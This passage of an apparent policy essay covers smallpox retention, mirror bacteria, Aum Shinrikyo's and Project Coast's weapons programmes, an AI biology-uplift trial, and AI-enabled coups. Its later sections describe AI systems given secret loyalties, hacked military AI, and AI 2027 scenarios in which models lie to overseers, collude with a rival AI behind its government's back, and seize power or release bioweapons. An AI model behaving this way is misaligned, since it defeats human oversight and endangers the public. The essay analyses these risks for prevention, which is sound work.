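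Destroying the known stocks would also make it easier to judge any later discovery of the virus. D. A. Henderson, who had directed the eradication campaign, wanted the world to treat possession after an agreed date as a crime against humanity. The 1946 atomic plan relied on the same kind of "red light" warning. The two custodians now have a lawful reason to hold variola, which makes it harder to object to what they do with it.

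Supporters of retention respond that destroying the known vials would leave any unknown ones in place. If smallpox came back from a forgotten freezer or a secret weapons stock, doctors would need drugs and tests that work on the real virus. The United States and Russia have both supported retention, even at a heated Assembly session, described in the newspaper Dawn, where other countries wanted the samples destroyed.

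It is less clear how much of this work needs live virus. A 2010 review for WHO concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, according to Asher. In 2018 most of the advisory committee thought that vaccine developers needed no live variola beyond the studies already approved. Members were split over whether diagnostic tests needed it. The majority wanted to keep the virus for drug development, especially for a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which American regulators had approved that July.

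In 2021 the same regulators approved that second drug, brincidofovir, which attacks the virus by a different mechanism. The main evidence that both drugs work came from animals infected with related viruses, because nobody can run a trial on smallpox patients. In September 2026 Russia registered a third drug, developed at VECTOR, according to WAM's *Russia registers new locally developed smallpox drug Neokh-14* (2026). It is chemically close to tecovirimat, so it adds less than a wholly new type would. More drugs are still useful, since a virus can become resistant to one. But the need that the majority named in 2018 is now much weaker, and the argument for keeping the virus has moved towards general preparedness and mpox.

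Activists had already complained about this sort of drift after the 2010 review, noting that the number of approved projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero (People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*). People who run research programmes tend to find new reasons to continue them, and the two laboratories have staff and buildings that depend on the smallpox research.

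Synthesis has weakened the arguments both for keeping the virus and for destroying it. If a qualified laboratory could re-create the virus, scientists would not have to store it for decades in case they needed it in an emergency. But destroying the vials would no longer remove the danger, so it would achieve less than it would have in 1993. Scientists had already published a full sequence by 1996, although the People's Health Movement argues that nobody had sequenced the virus by then and that destroying the stocks that year would therefore have prevented this risk.

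The case for destroying the virus looks slightly stronger, mainly because keeping it risks an accident at either site and now brings little benefit. But the Assembly could not enforce destruction. Each of the two governments can decide alone to keep its vials, and other countries can only embarrass it.

### Mirror bacteria and the case for no holder at all

Some biologists now want the world to renounce mirror bacteria, a dangerous kind of organism that nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and the sugars in its DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that one could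 be possible in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report with their evidence. Several of them had earlier considered making such organisms a worthwhile long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They changed their minds after working through what would happen if one escaped.

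The group argued that a mirror bacterium might multiply in a person, an animal or a plant without triggering much of an immune response, because immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly be unable to attack it. It would find less food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. But the group thought that a robust enough strain could find enough to survive and spread, and nobody would have a way to remove it.

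No one can test this directly without making the organism. British government science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language summary of the debate. This is a serious objection to confident predictions of mass extinction but a weaker one to waiting, because the benefits of a whole mirror organism are also speculative and the scientists left room to reconsider if convincing evidence of safety appeared.

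A more practical worry is that a ban would also stop useful research. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. The 2024 group wants that work to continue and would ban only mirror cells that can reproduce. Some chemists fear that regulators would restrict much earlier steps, since a better method for making mirror proteins is useful for drugs but also brings a mirror cell closer. The atomic consultants of 1946 had the same trouble separating safe from dangerous activities.

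Keeping mirror bacteria at two laboratories, as is done with smallpox virus, would be a poor way to control them. Laboratories can store smallpox virus with some confidence because doctors know how it spreads and have a vaccine that stops it. A RAND strategy from July 2026 argues that the first successful experiment with mirror bacteria might make containment impossible (Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*). The strategy rejects secrecy as unworkable because the materials and skills are spread around the world. It also warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent, and urges the United States to begin with China.

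This approach has the advantage that it would start early, like the talks Bohr wanted on the atomic bomb. No country has a stock of mirror bacteria to protect or a lead to lose, so a government could now give up the goal of creating them and lose almost nothing. Most countries that surrendered variola also lost almost nothing.

In mid-2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found prevention harder than the broad scientific agreement would suggest. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning that year, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the science and possible rules. Proposals include refusing to fund mirror organisms, screening orders for unusual biochemical components, and limiting the help that AI systems can give. They depend on funders, suppliers and governments choosing to adopt them.

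A norm among scientists would not restrain people who want to cause mass death, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that sought biological weapons in the 1990s. For now, such a group could not make a mirror bacterium, because that still requires major scientific advances and a lot of money. If respectable laboratories make those advances for other reasons, the norm will protect people much less.

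## Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme and its foreign branches

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a private group that sought mass-casualty weapons while operating in several countries. It used the nerve agent sarin to attack the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It also tried several times to kill people with biological agents, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts harmed no one.

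The fullest public account of Aum Shinrikyo's foreign branches is *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It appeared seven months after the Tokyo subway attack, before most of the trials had finished, and the investigators could not confirm many of the Russian and Japanese press reports they had collected.

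### A sect organised like a government

Shoko Asahara, a legally blind former yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987 and came to teach that only his followers would survive a coming apocalypse. He ruled through some two dozen "ministries" that mirrored those of the Japanese state. Russians made up most of the membership, but Japanese followers held all the top posts. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* estimates that roughly a dozen people personally committed the crimes. Each crime made it harder for them to leave. Ordinary members staffed the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for.

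Asahara recruited scientists easily. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the sarin team, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied virology. Recruiters also sought soldiers, police officers and employees of defence companies.

Recruits often gave Aum everything they owned. The sect also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, and it sold Asahara's bath water at $20 a bottle. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Aum's wealth grew from about $4.3 million in 1989 to more than $1 billion in 1995.

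That growth began after August 1989, when the Tokyo authorities registered Aum as a religious corporation. Registration brought large tax breaks, and the law kept officials from looking into a religion's activities or doctrine. The police could still investigate crimes, but Japanese officials told the Senate staff that this was nearly impossible in practice. In November 1989, members of Aum murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. The police arrested nobody for the murders until 1995. In February 1990, Asahara and 24 of his followers ran for parliament and all lost badly. He then decided to bring about the apocalypse instead of waiting for it.

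### Followers, land and purchases abroad

Aum found its largest following in Russia, where a parliamentary committee counted 35,000 members. Kiyohide Hayakawa, the "construction minister" who supervised the foreign branches, went there 21 times between 1992 and 1995. He helped buy a military transport helicopter, and documents that police later seized from him include a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. It is unclear whether he ever asked a seller. Oleg Lobov, secretary of the Russian Security Council, admitted meeting Aum officials and said they had duped him.

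In Australia, Aum set up two companies in 1993 and used one to buy Banjawarn, a 500,000-acre sheep station in the remote west. Asahara flew in that September with 24 followers, and the group set up a laboratory there. Hayakawa wanted to export uranium ore from the property. Australian investigators later found traces of sarin in soil and wool near the carcasses of about 29 sheep. Aum put the station up for sale soon after the Matsumoto attack and sold it at a large loss.

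The New York office, which Aum registered as a charity, sold fewer than a hundred books a year. Its staff spent much of their effort trying to buy lasers, measuring instruments and scientific software, and a purchasing agent in California shipped other goods. Two members learned to fly helicopters in Florida. Another Aum company officially bought computer parts in Taiwan. Press estimates of the money sent there range from $25 million to $300 million, which shows how little is known about Aum's finances.

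### Why the biology failed and the sarin did not

Later research casts doubt on the Senate investigators' 1995 claim that Aum had produced several biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) drew on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Aum attempted biological attacks in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993, including near parliament and the Imperial Palace, but nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank, almost drowned, and showed no symptoms afterwards. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the 2012 study, thinks Aum most likely never had an organism that could hurt anyone.

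Lack of skill explains much of this. Endo had trained on viruses and had little practical knowledge of bacteria, which Aum was trying to use. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, presenting the study's first edition: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He thought chemistry was more forgiving because someone with the right training can follow a recipe. Aum had a member with that training, Tsuchiya.

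Aum was also badly run. Asahara started and dropped projects on a whim, and his followers divided their time between real weapons and fantasies such as plasma guns and earthquake machines. The biological team began large-scale production without first confirming that its material was dangerous. Asahara eventually concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

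Secrecy also hurt the programme, because Aum could not ask outside specialists what it was doing wrong. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing of any weapons, but Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid. It dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and had to start again later.

The sect had enough money and patience to keep trying, and by 1994 it could make sarin. World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* gives seven deaths from the Matsumoto attack, while Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* gives eight. The Tokyo subway attack killed 13 or 14 people, depending on the count, and thousands needed treatment. The totals differ partly because some victims died years later. Aum had hoped to kill far more people, but its methods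 on the subway were crude.

### Who knew what before the subway attack

Authorities in four countries, and at least one American company, had some reason to be suspicious of Aum before 20 March 1995.

| Country | What people there had learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Years of complaints about kidnappings and assaults; foul-smelling residue from a 1993 biological attempt; signs of sarin near Aum's commune | Police seldom investigated, and left their samples of the residue untested until after the subway attack |
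| Australia | In September 1993, customs officers found dangerous chemicals in the luggage of Asahara's party | Officers seized the chemicals, a court fined two men about $1,750 each, and officials later refused Asahara a visa |
| Russia | Parents of members sued Aum from late 1992 | The Justice Ministry cancelled Aum's registration in July 1994, and Moscow officials registered it again a few weeks later |
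| United States | In August 1993, a manufacturer became suspicious of an order and contacted export officials | The sale fell through, but no agency saw Aum as a threat |

Each of these events had an ordinary explanation at the time, though the pattern is easy to see now. The men in Perth said they needed the chemicals to mine gold, and sects that split families are a fairly common problem for courts. American intelligence agencies were looking for weapons programmes run by states. One counterterrorism officer told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Aum "simply were not on anybody's radar screen". The investigators found that American agencies needed to share more information with each other, and asked whether governments needed a new agreement on sharing information about such groups.

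But the worst failure was within Japan, where the police had most of the evidence and jurisdiction over the leaders and the main weapons plant. They were slow to act because Aum was a religion, and because a complaint in one prefecture did not necessarily reach detectives in another. Kakimi, a former official of the National Police Agency, told Asahi Shimbun that he still wondered whether the police could have decided on a search sooner. When they finally planned a search for March 1995, soldiers who belonged to Aum warned the group, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and Aum attacked the subway in response. The police raided its buildings two days later and later arrested about 400 members.

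Foreign branches therefore seem to have helped Aum less than its legal protection at home did. They gave it a helicopter, a place to test sarin unobserved, and many followers who had no part in the weapons work. They also exposed it to detection. The Australian court fined Endo and Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, and Japanese police later arrested both men over the subway attack. Eighteen months before that attack, a Japanese detective who knew of the Australian case would have had good reason to ask why Aum's "health minister" was flying abroad with dangerous chemicals.

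Aum also had no weapons plant abroad. Once the police had seized the complex near Mount Fuji and arrested the leaders, the foreign offices had no means of continuing the weapons programme.

### Project Coast and the advantages of a state

South Africa's apartheid government started a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in 1981. It put Wouter Basson, an army doctor of about thirty, in charge. He worked through companies that looked private but were funded by the military, mainly Delta G Scientific for chemistry and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biology. Other companies and agents abroad moved funds and made purchases. A committee of senior officers was supposed to supervise him. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the abuses of the apartheid years, held hearings on the programme in 1998. It found that the military command had been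 grossly negligent in paying for work it did not understand and had made no effort to understand.

Basson could use state money to hire qualified scientists instead of converting them to a religion. He had no reason to fear a police raid, so he never had to dismantle his laboratories in a panic. Deniability suited his superiors, who could truthfully say they did not know the details, but it also meant that hardly anyone could tell whether a payment to a foreign company was for the programme's equipment or something else. Prosecutors later charged Basson with fraud and murder, and a court acquitted him of all charges in 2002.

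Coast is not known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack. Scientists told the commission about poisons meant to kill individual opponents of the government. President de Klerk forced Basson to retire after an inquiry in 1992, and the government closed Coast down as apartheid ended. Aum had no superior who could close its programme in this way. After Basson's dismissal, American and British diplomats worried that he would take his expertise abroad, and in 1995 Nelson Mandela's government employed him again as a military doctor, partly to keep him in the country.

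Working across borders helped Basson more in court than it had helped Asahara. The trial judge threw out charges that Basson had conspired to murder people outside South Africa, partly because the killings would have taken place abroad. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2005 that this was a mistake, but prosecutors did not bring the charges again.

### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Aum had money, laboratories, time and people willing to kill, but no one who could do the biology. An AI model that could teach laboratory work might remove that obstacle, and the best direct evidence on whether it does comes from a 2025 trial.

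Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without technical instruction on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

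The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four AI users (5.2%) and five of the others (6.6%) did, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI users were somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and they tended to get further through each procedure before giving up or running out of time. When the researchers pooled the five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a modest harm.

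Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This is surprising because the available models included OpenAI's o3, which had beaten 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Perhaps novices, unlike experts, don't know which questions to ask and can't spot a bad answer. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks, and AI users asked for the correct materials no more often than the other group did.

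The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give most novices a virologist's skills, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Outside forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. So few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval for the main result includes a true success rate of about 17% among AI users, compared with the 6.6% who succeeded without AI.

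An increase of that size would matter a great deal. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% (range 0.15% to 13%) if AI let a further 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. These numbers rely heavily on expert judgement, and Righetti is also a senior author of the trial. They cover only individuals and very small groups, so they are of little use for estimating the risk from an organisation with Aum's resources.

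The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a terrorist. The researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, and they broke the project into separate, simplified tasks. But the trial may also understate the danger, because developers have replaced the models several times since and people have had another year to get used to working with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have come out.

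The newer evidence mostly concerns people who already have some training. In early 2026, Transformer reported on exercises in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to get dangerous help from their latest models. The models generally made experts faster, but confused novices with vague or flattering answers and poor strategic advice. Most of the biosecurity specialists it interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about beginners. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, published in August 2026, a former American health official made a similar point, saying that AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of success. Axios also reported that Stanford researchers had used AI to create new viruses that kill bacteria. Skilled scientists still had to do a lot of manual laboratory work for that project, and a virus that infects people would be much harder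 to design.

A group like Aum falls between the novices in the trial and the scientists at Stanford in expertise. Endo had scientific training, but in the wrong specialty, and neither he nor his colleagues seem to have recognised how little they had achieved. Such people could gain more from a competent adviser than beginners do, though advice would not have stopped Asahara from changing his mind.

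AI might also make it easier for a group to get expert advice in secret. Any specialist Aum consulted could have informed on it, so it mostly did without them. A group could get advice from a model running on its own computers without anyone outside finding out. If it used a commercial service, the developer could see the questions and refuse to answer them. Several developers have also set thresholds of biological risk at which they promise stronger safeguards.

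## An AI-enabled coup that reaches beyond one country

Aum Shinrikyo and Project Coast both depended on people who could reveal secrets, quit or do their jobs badly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that AI systems could replace such people. A few plotters, or even one, might then seize a state, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters already hold powerful positions as heads of state, military officials or leaders of frontier AI projects. Some might start with modest ambitions and go further when they saw an opportunity.

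Davidson and colleagues mostly analyze a coup in a single country. They discuss the consequences abroad in a few sentences and footnotes, so the case for a coup that spreads across borders is much less developed.

### Why a coup needs cooperation

A coup can begin with very few soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Davidson and colleagues cite examples in Gabon, Dahomey (now Benin) and Ghana that took 150, 60 and 10 soldiers respectively. Forces that small could not have defeated an army, so they relied on the rest of the army standing aside out of fear, sympathy or confusion about what was happening.

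In a mature democracy, soldiers generally support the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same. A plotter would struggle to recruit them and could not count on the rest to stand aside. Even after taking the capital, the plotter would need officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Dean Ball and 80,000 Hours also describe this need for other people's cooperation as a check on power.

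Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could have AI systems that are openly loyal to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

### Open and secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues say a system has a "singular loyalty" if it serves one person or a small group above all others. This loyalty can be open or hidden. An army under pressure from a rival might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone specifying which comes first. An AI company might train its automated engineers to follow any legal instruction, and it might be legal to tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive.

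Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be blindly obedient by default. They expect pressure for systems that follow the law, and close scrutiny of those that armies and governments use. But leaders can use their authority to demand obedience. It is also hard to say in advance when a machine should refuse an order. A robot that follows the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously, and a president with better AI advisers could search for such loopholes.

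Secret loyalties are harder to guard against because the system appears to serve its owner. A simple backdoor makes a model misbehave in response to a particular cue, but Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that would pursue someone's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had planned for. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to put even a crude secret loyalty into a prominent model without coworkers noticing.

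Automated AI research could make it much easier to build secret loyalties into AI models. A chief executive could order AI systems, instead of engineers, to make a model loyal to him, and each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next. By the time an army tested its new weapons, the tampering might be several generations old. A model with the same secret loyalty might even have written the test software.

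Detection methods could improve too, and Davidson and colleagues accept that these methods might keep pace. That depends largely on whether inspectors have AI as good as the developer's and can examine how the developer trained the model.

### Exclusive access as a route to power

If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use it to resist. But Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI to narrow, because training costs are rising and governments may merge projects for security. They also list trends in the other direction, which they consider weaker. Over twenty groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020, up from four before then, and cheaper methods or stolen weights could help others catch up.

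A short lead could become a large one if AI speeds up its own development. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at the recent rate. A rival four months behind would face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If that progress came at a steady pace, a rival one month behind would be missing about nine months of ordinary progress, which is serious but much easier to survive.

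That smaller gap may be closer to the real one. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and in its scenario, two strong rivals are only a month behind the leader.

Access to AI models could also narrow inside a company. Many employees of AI companies have used models without the usual safety restrictions because their research required it. If AI took over the research, managers would have less reason to give them this access. Safety rules could have the same effect, since a company that withholds a dangerous model from the public and most of its staff may still let its chief executive use it. Senior officials could demand similar access, citing national security.

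### The size of an AI workforce

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much work a small group could get from AI. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company will have chips equal to about 100 million Nvidia H100s by 2030. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assume that the company gets 40% of that in practice. The total is 8 × 10²² operations a second, which they round up to 10²³.

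They then divide by the computing power of a human brain. Estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the company could run from 1 million to 10 billion copies at roughly human speed. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the roughly 1,800 hours an average American works.

| Brain's computing power (operations a second) | Copies the company could run | Equivalent in full-time human workers |
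|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | About 5 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | About 500 million |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | About 50 billion |

Davidson and colleagues find the upper end of the range more plausible. They think recent AI progress fits the lower estimates of the brain's computing power, and that AI will help researchers get more out of each chip.

The estimate assumes that AI does as much with each operation as a brain does. If AI needed 100 times as many operations for the same work, the range would fall to between 10,000 and 100 million copies. With a tenth as many chips, the company could run a tenth as many copies. The estimate also assumes that the company uses every chip to run copies, leaving none to train new models or serve customers. The company could make its copies think faster, but then it could run fewer of them.

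A more basic assumption is that adding workers gets more done. That may be true of searching software for weaknesses, but weapons research has to wait for tests and factories. Davidson and colleagues concede that extra staff help less with political strategy than with technology. A president with a million advisers might get a plan only slightly better than one written by a hundred.

Even at the low end, though, 5 million AI workers would equal a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide, and nearly forty times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project. The argument therefore works with far fewer than billions of copies, but it depends on AI being able to do the relevant jobs at least as well as human experts, which the calculation assumes without demonstrating.

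### From AI workers to control of a state

Once enough autonomous weapons are in service, a plotter could use them to seize power by commanding them openly, by relying on a loyalty secretly built into them, or by hacking them. The plotter would not need all of them, because coups have depended on most of the armed forces not intervening. Hacking could disable some weapons while others occupied the capital. Hacking would be easier if the same AI had designed most of the weapons, since they might share the same flaws.

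A plotter might also build a force in secret. In one of Davidson and colleagues' illustrations, a company that has automated its own work acquires factories and a large robot workforce. When officials try to break up the company's monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones to use against the government. Until now, a private army has needed so many workers that a government would hear of it early.

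Other methods would work without robot soldiers. A head of state with far better AI than the opposition could win elections by large margins, watch critics closely and prosecute them selectively. AI advisers could also find legal ways to gradually weaken courts and parliament. In another scenario, officers hack the AI system that most of the military uses for advice and make it tell everyone that a coup has already succeeded.

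Davidson and colleagues say a coup of this kind would take AI far more capable than that of 2025. Models have improved since then, but no army has replaced its soldiers with autonomous machines. The lack of such AI is a strong objection to the idea of a robot coup in the near future. It is a weaker objection to gradual political methods, which need AI much better than the opposition's but could leave the existing army in place. Rules for military AI also take years to agree, so governments would have to start work on them before the danger was obvious.

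### A lead large enough to dominate other countries

Davidson and colleagues think that the leaders of a coup in the country with the best AI could end up controlling the rest of the world. They suggest that the coup's leaders might use their advantage to stop other states from developing powerful AI, build weapons that upset the military balance, or simply keep their economy growing faster than any other.

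Foreign powers have sometimes reversed coups, as when French troops restored Gabon's president within days of a military takeover. But no outside army could reverse a coup in Washington or Beijing, so foreign governments would have to choose between dealing with the new rulers and risking war with them.

The American atomic monopoly never made the Soviet Union accept an agreement, which gives some reason to doubt that a technological lead brings control over other countries. An illegitimate American government today would face other nuclear powers from the start. It would also need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machinery to make advanced chips, at least until AI helped it replace them.

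Unlike uranium, AI could help develop more advanced AI. If a country's lead grew quickly enough after a coup, rivals might have little time to respond before the new rulers found a way around nuclear deterrence. AI's ability to get around deterrence is much less certain than its ability to help someone take over a government, so national coups seem considerably more likely than world domination by this route.

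### Compromised systems in other countries

A small group might gain power over foreign governments by selling them AI that is secretly loyal to the group. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so their ministries and armies might buy systems from abroad. A company could place secretly loyal AI in its own country's armed forces in much the same way. Buying weapons from a local manufacturer would not necessarily protect a country, because the manufacturer might use the same foreign AI to design them.

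Such systems could help a coup without using force. An AI adviser in a foreign ministry could make sanctions look hopeless, or leave out evidence that an election abroad was fraudulent. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a leading project could hack its competitors and make their models secretly loyal to it, so switching suppliers might not solve the problem.

Rival powers are unlikely to buy military AI from each other, so the countries most exposed are the leading country's allies and the smaller states that depend on it. These countries would otherwise be best placed to object to a coup there. But each additional foreign customer also raises the chance that some government finds a hidden loyalty in the AI and warns the others, which would expose the group in several countries at once.

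### A bargain between leaders of rival states

Two rulers who each controlled their own country's AI might agree to help each other stay in power. They could divide up markets or territory and promise not to support each other's opponents. Rulers have made such bargains before, but had good reason to distrust them. Hitler broke his 1939 pact with Stalin in less than two years. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could make treaties of non-interference permanent, which would stop outsiders from ever reversing a coup.

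Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast, describes how AI might enforce a treaty between governments that do not trust each other. The governments jointly design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to carry out the agreement. Each then replaces its chips with new ones that run only that AI, while inspectors check that both sides keep pace. If one government broke the treaty when the work was 30% complete, it would have to fight 30% of its own AI infrastructure as well as all of the other side's. The scheme requires a reliable way to make a superintelligence follow a written agreement, which nobody has.

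In the scenario's "slowdown" ending, the committee overseeing an American company, OpenBrain, votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and fear that the AI has harmful goals of its own. Researchers later question isolated copies of the company's most advanced model and catch them in contradictory lies. The President then merges the five trailing American developers into the project, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The committee that controls the AI now has ten to twenty members, half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President.

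Some members of the group fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because their allies or the AI might betray them. Researchers can also read the models' reasoning in plain English, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. Every committee member can see records of the others' AI use. These checks protect members from one another but do much less to protect anyone outside the group.

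By mid-2028 both the United States and China rely on superhuman AI for advice, and the American system is the stronger. China's system secretly tells the American one that it has no loyalty to China and would betray the country. The two systems agree to divide the resources of space, with most going to the American side. They also write a decoy treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. The American AI reports the whole discussion to the White House, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the decoy.

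Both governments accept the treaty. In 2030 pro-democracy protests spread through China, the state's AI systems sabotage its effort to suppress them, and a bloodless coup follows. Other governments fall in similar ways. Countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is obviously controlled by the United States.

In this story, AI systems make the bargain, rather than two conspiring rulers. American leaders know its real terms, but Chinese leaders don't, and they lose their country as a result. The story is better evidence for the danger of depending on a compromised AI than for the danger of a pact between presidents. Such a pact seems possible, but each ruler would have to trust the AI that enforces the treaty and believe that the other ruler had not tampered with it.

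The new order in the slowdown ending includes elections in China and far less poverty, and most people do well. But people outside the United States have no representative on the committee whose AI arranged it. The committee members discuss whether the AI should balance the interests of all humans or only those of Americans, then mostly avoid the question.

*AI 2027* leaves open whether power would stay concentrated, although Rodriguez and Cox describe it as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. An appendix describes two outcomes as equally plausible. The committee might give up its power, perhaps after a member alerted Congress, or it might purge dissenters and rule indefinitely. In the second case, the AI could offer members a plan with little risk of failure and perhaps no violence, which might tempt people who would never have ordered soldiers into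 the streets.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the ending a forecast, not a recommendation. It was their best guess at how humans might stay in charge from that starting point, and they say it makes optimistic assumptions about controlling AI. A detailed story can reveal gaps in a plan, but the detail does not make the story more likely. In July 2026 the same group published a different proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

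### Losing power to the AI

Anyone who used AI to seize power might not keep that power. Davidson and colleagues think a coup could succeed for a while with AI that only pretended to be loyal, until the AI seized power itself. A plotter would probably avoid a visibly unreliable system, so the danger comes from one that had passed every test.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not slow down. The American and Chinese systems agree on a joint successor, which both governments trust to keep the peace. In 2030 the successor releases biological weapons in major cities and kills nearly everyone. Even in the slowdown ending, when developers ask a model they consider safe for the most dangerous thing it could do, it produces a plan for a mirror organism. A group that captured such a model for political purposes would also have the means to cause mass death.

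The possibility of betrayal by the AI might deter a cautious plotter, but one who feared that a rival was about to act might take the risk. The public would lose control of its government whether the coup leader or the AI ended up in power.

### Rules for how models behave

AI developers write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and train the models to follow them. Davidson and colleagues want these documents to require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system.

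The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power among the few things its model Claude must never do, even at Anthropic's request. Its reasoning is that power grabs have traditionally needed many people's help, so people could block them by refusing, and an AI's refusal should provide the same protection. In less flagrant cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built for a government or for internal research could matter far more in a coup than a public chatbot.

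The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec were less direct. They ruled out using models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation, or eroding participation in civic processes. These rules cover several methods a would-be autocrat might use, though a plotter inside a government could present many of the individual tasks as ordinary administration.

Davidson and colleagues also want AI to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Both companies' documents have discouraged models from reporting users on their own initiative, because a model can misread a situation or fall for a hoax. A developer could address this by authorising a reporting channel in advance and having people check each report.

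It is harder to decide how AI should act when its rules are unclear. If it followed the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers could have hidden intentions. If it deferred to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relied on its own reading of the text, someone might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues have no complete answer, but recommend testing rules and models on a very large number of awkward cases before anyone depends on them.

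The developer's leaders are most able to remove these rules, because they can rewrite the document or train a private version of the model without it. A law would be harder to change than a company policy, and changing a contract would require both sides to agree. But a government that dislikes a contract can threaten to buy elsewhere or use emergency powers.

### Audits, shared access and several suppliers

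Written rules don't constrain a model that only pretends to follow them, so Davidson and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the models, their training data and the code that produced them. They cite an exercise in which the teams with access to the training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, likewise found that black-box audits detected few of the secret loyalties in small test models, while inspecting the training data worked better.

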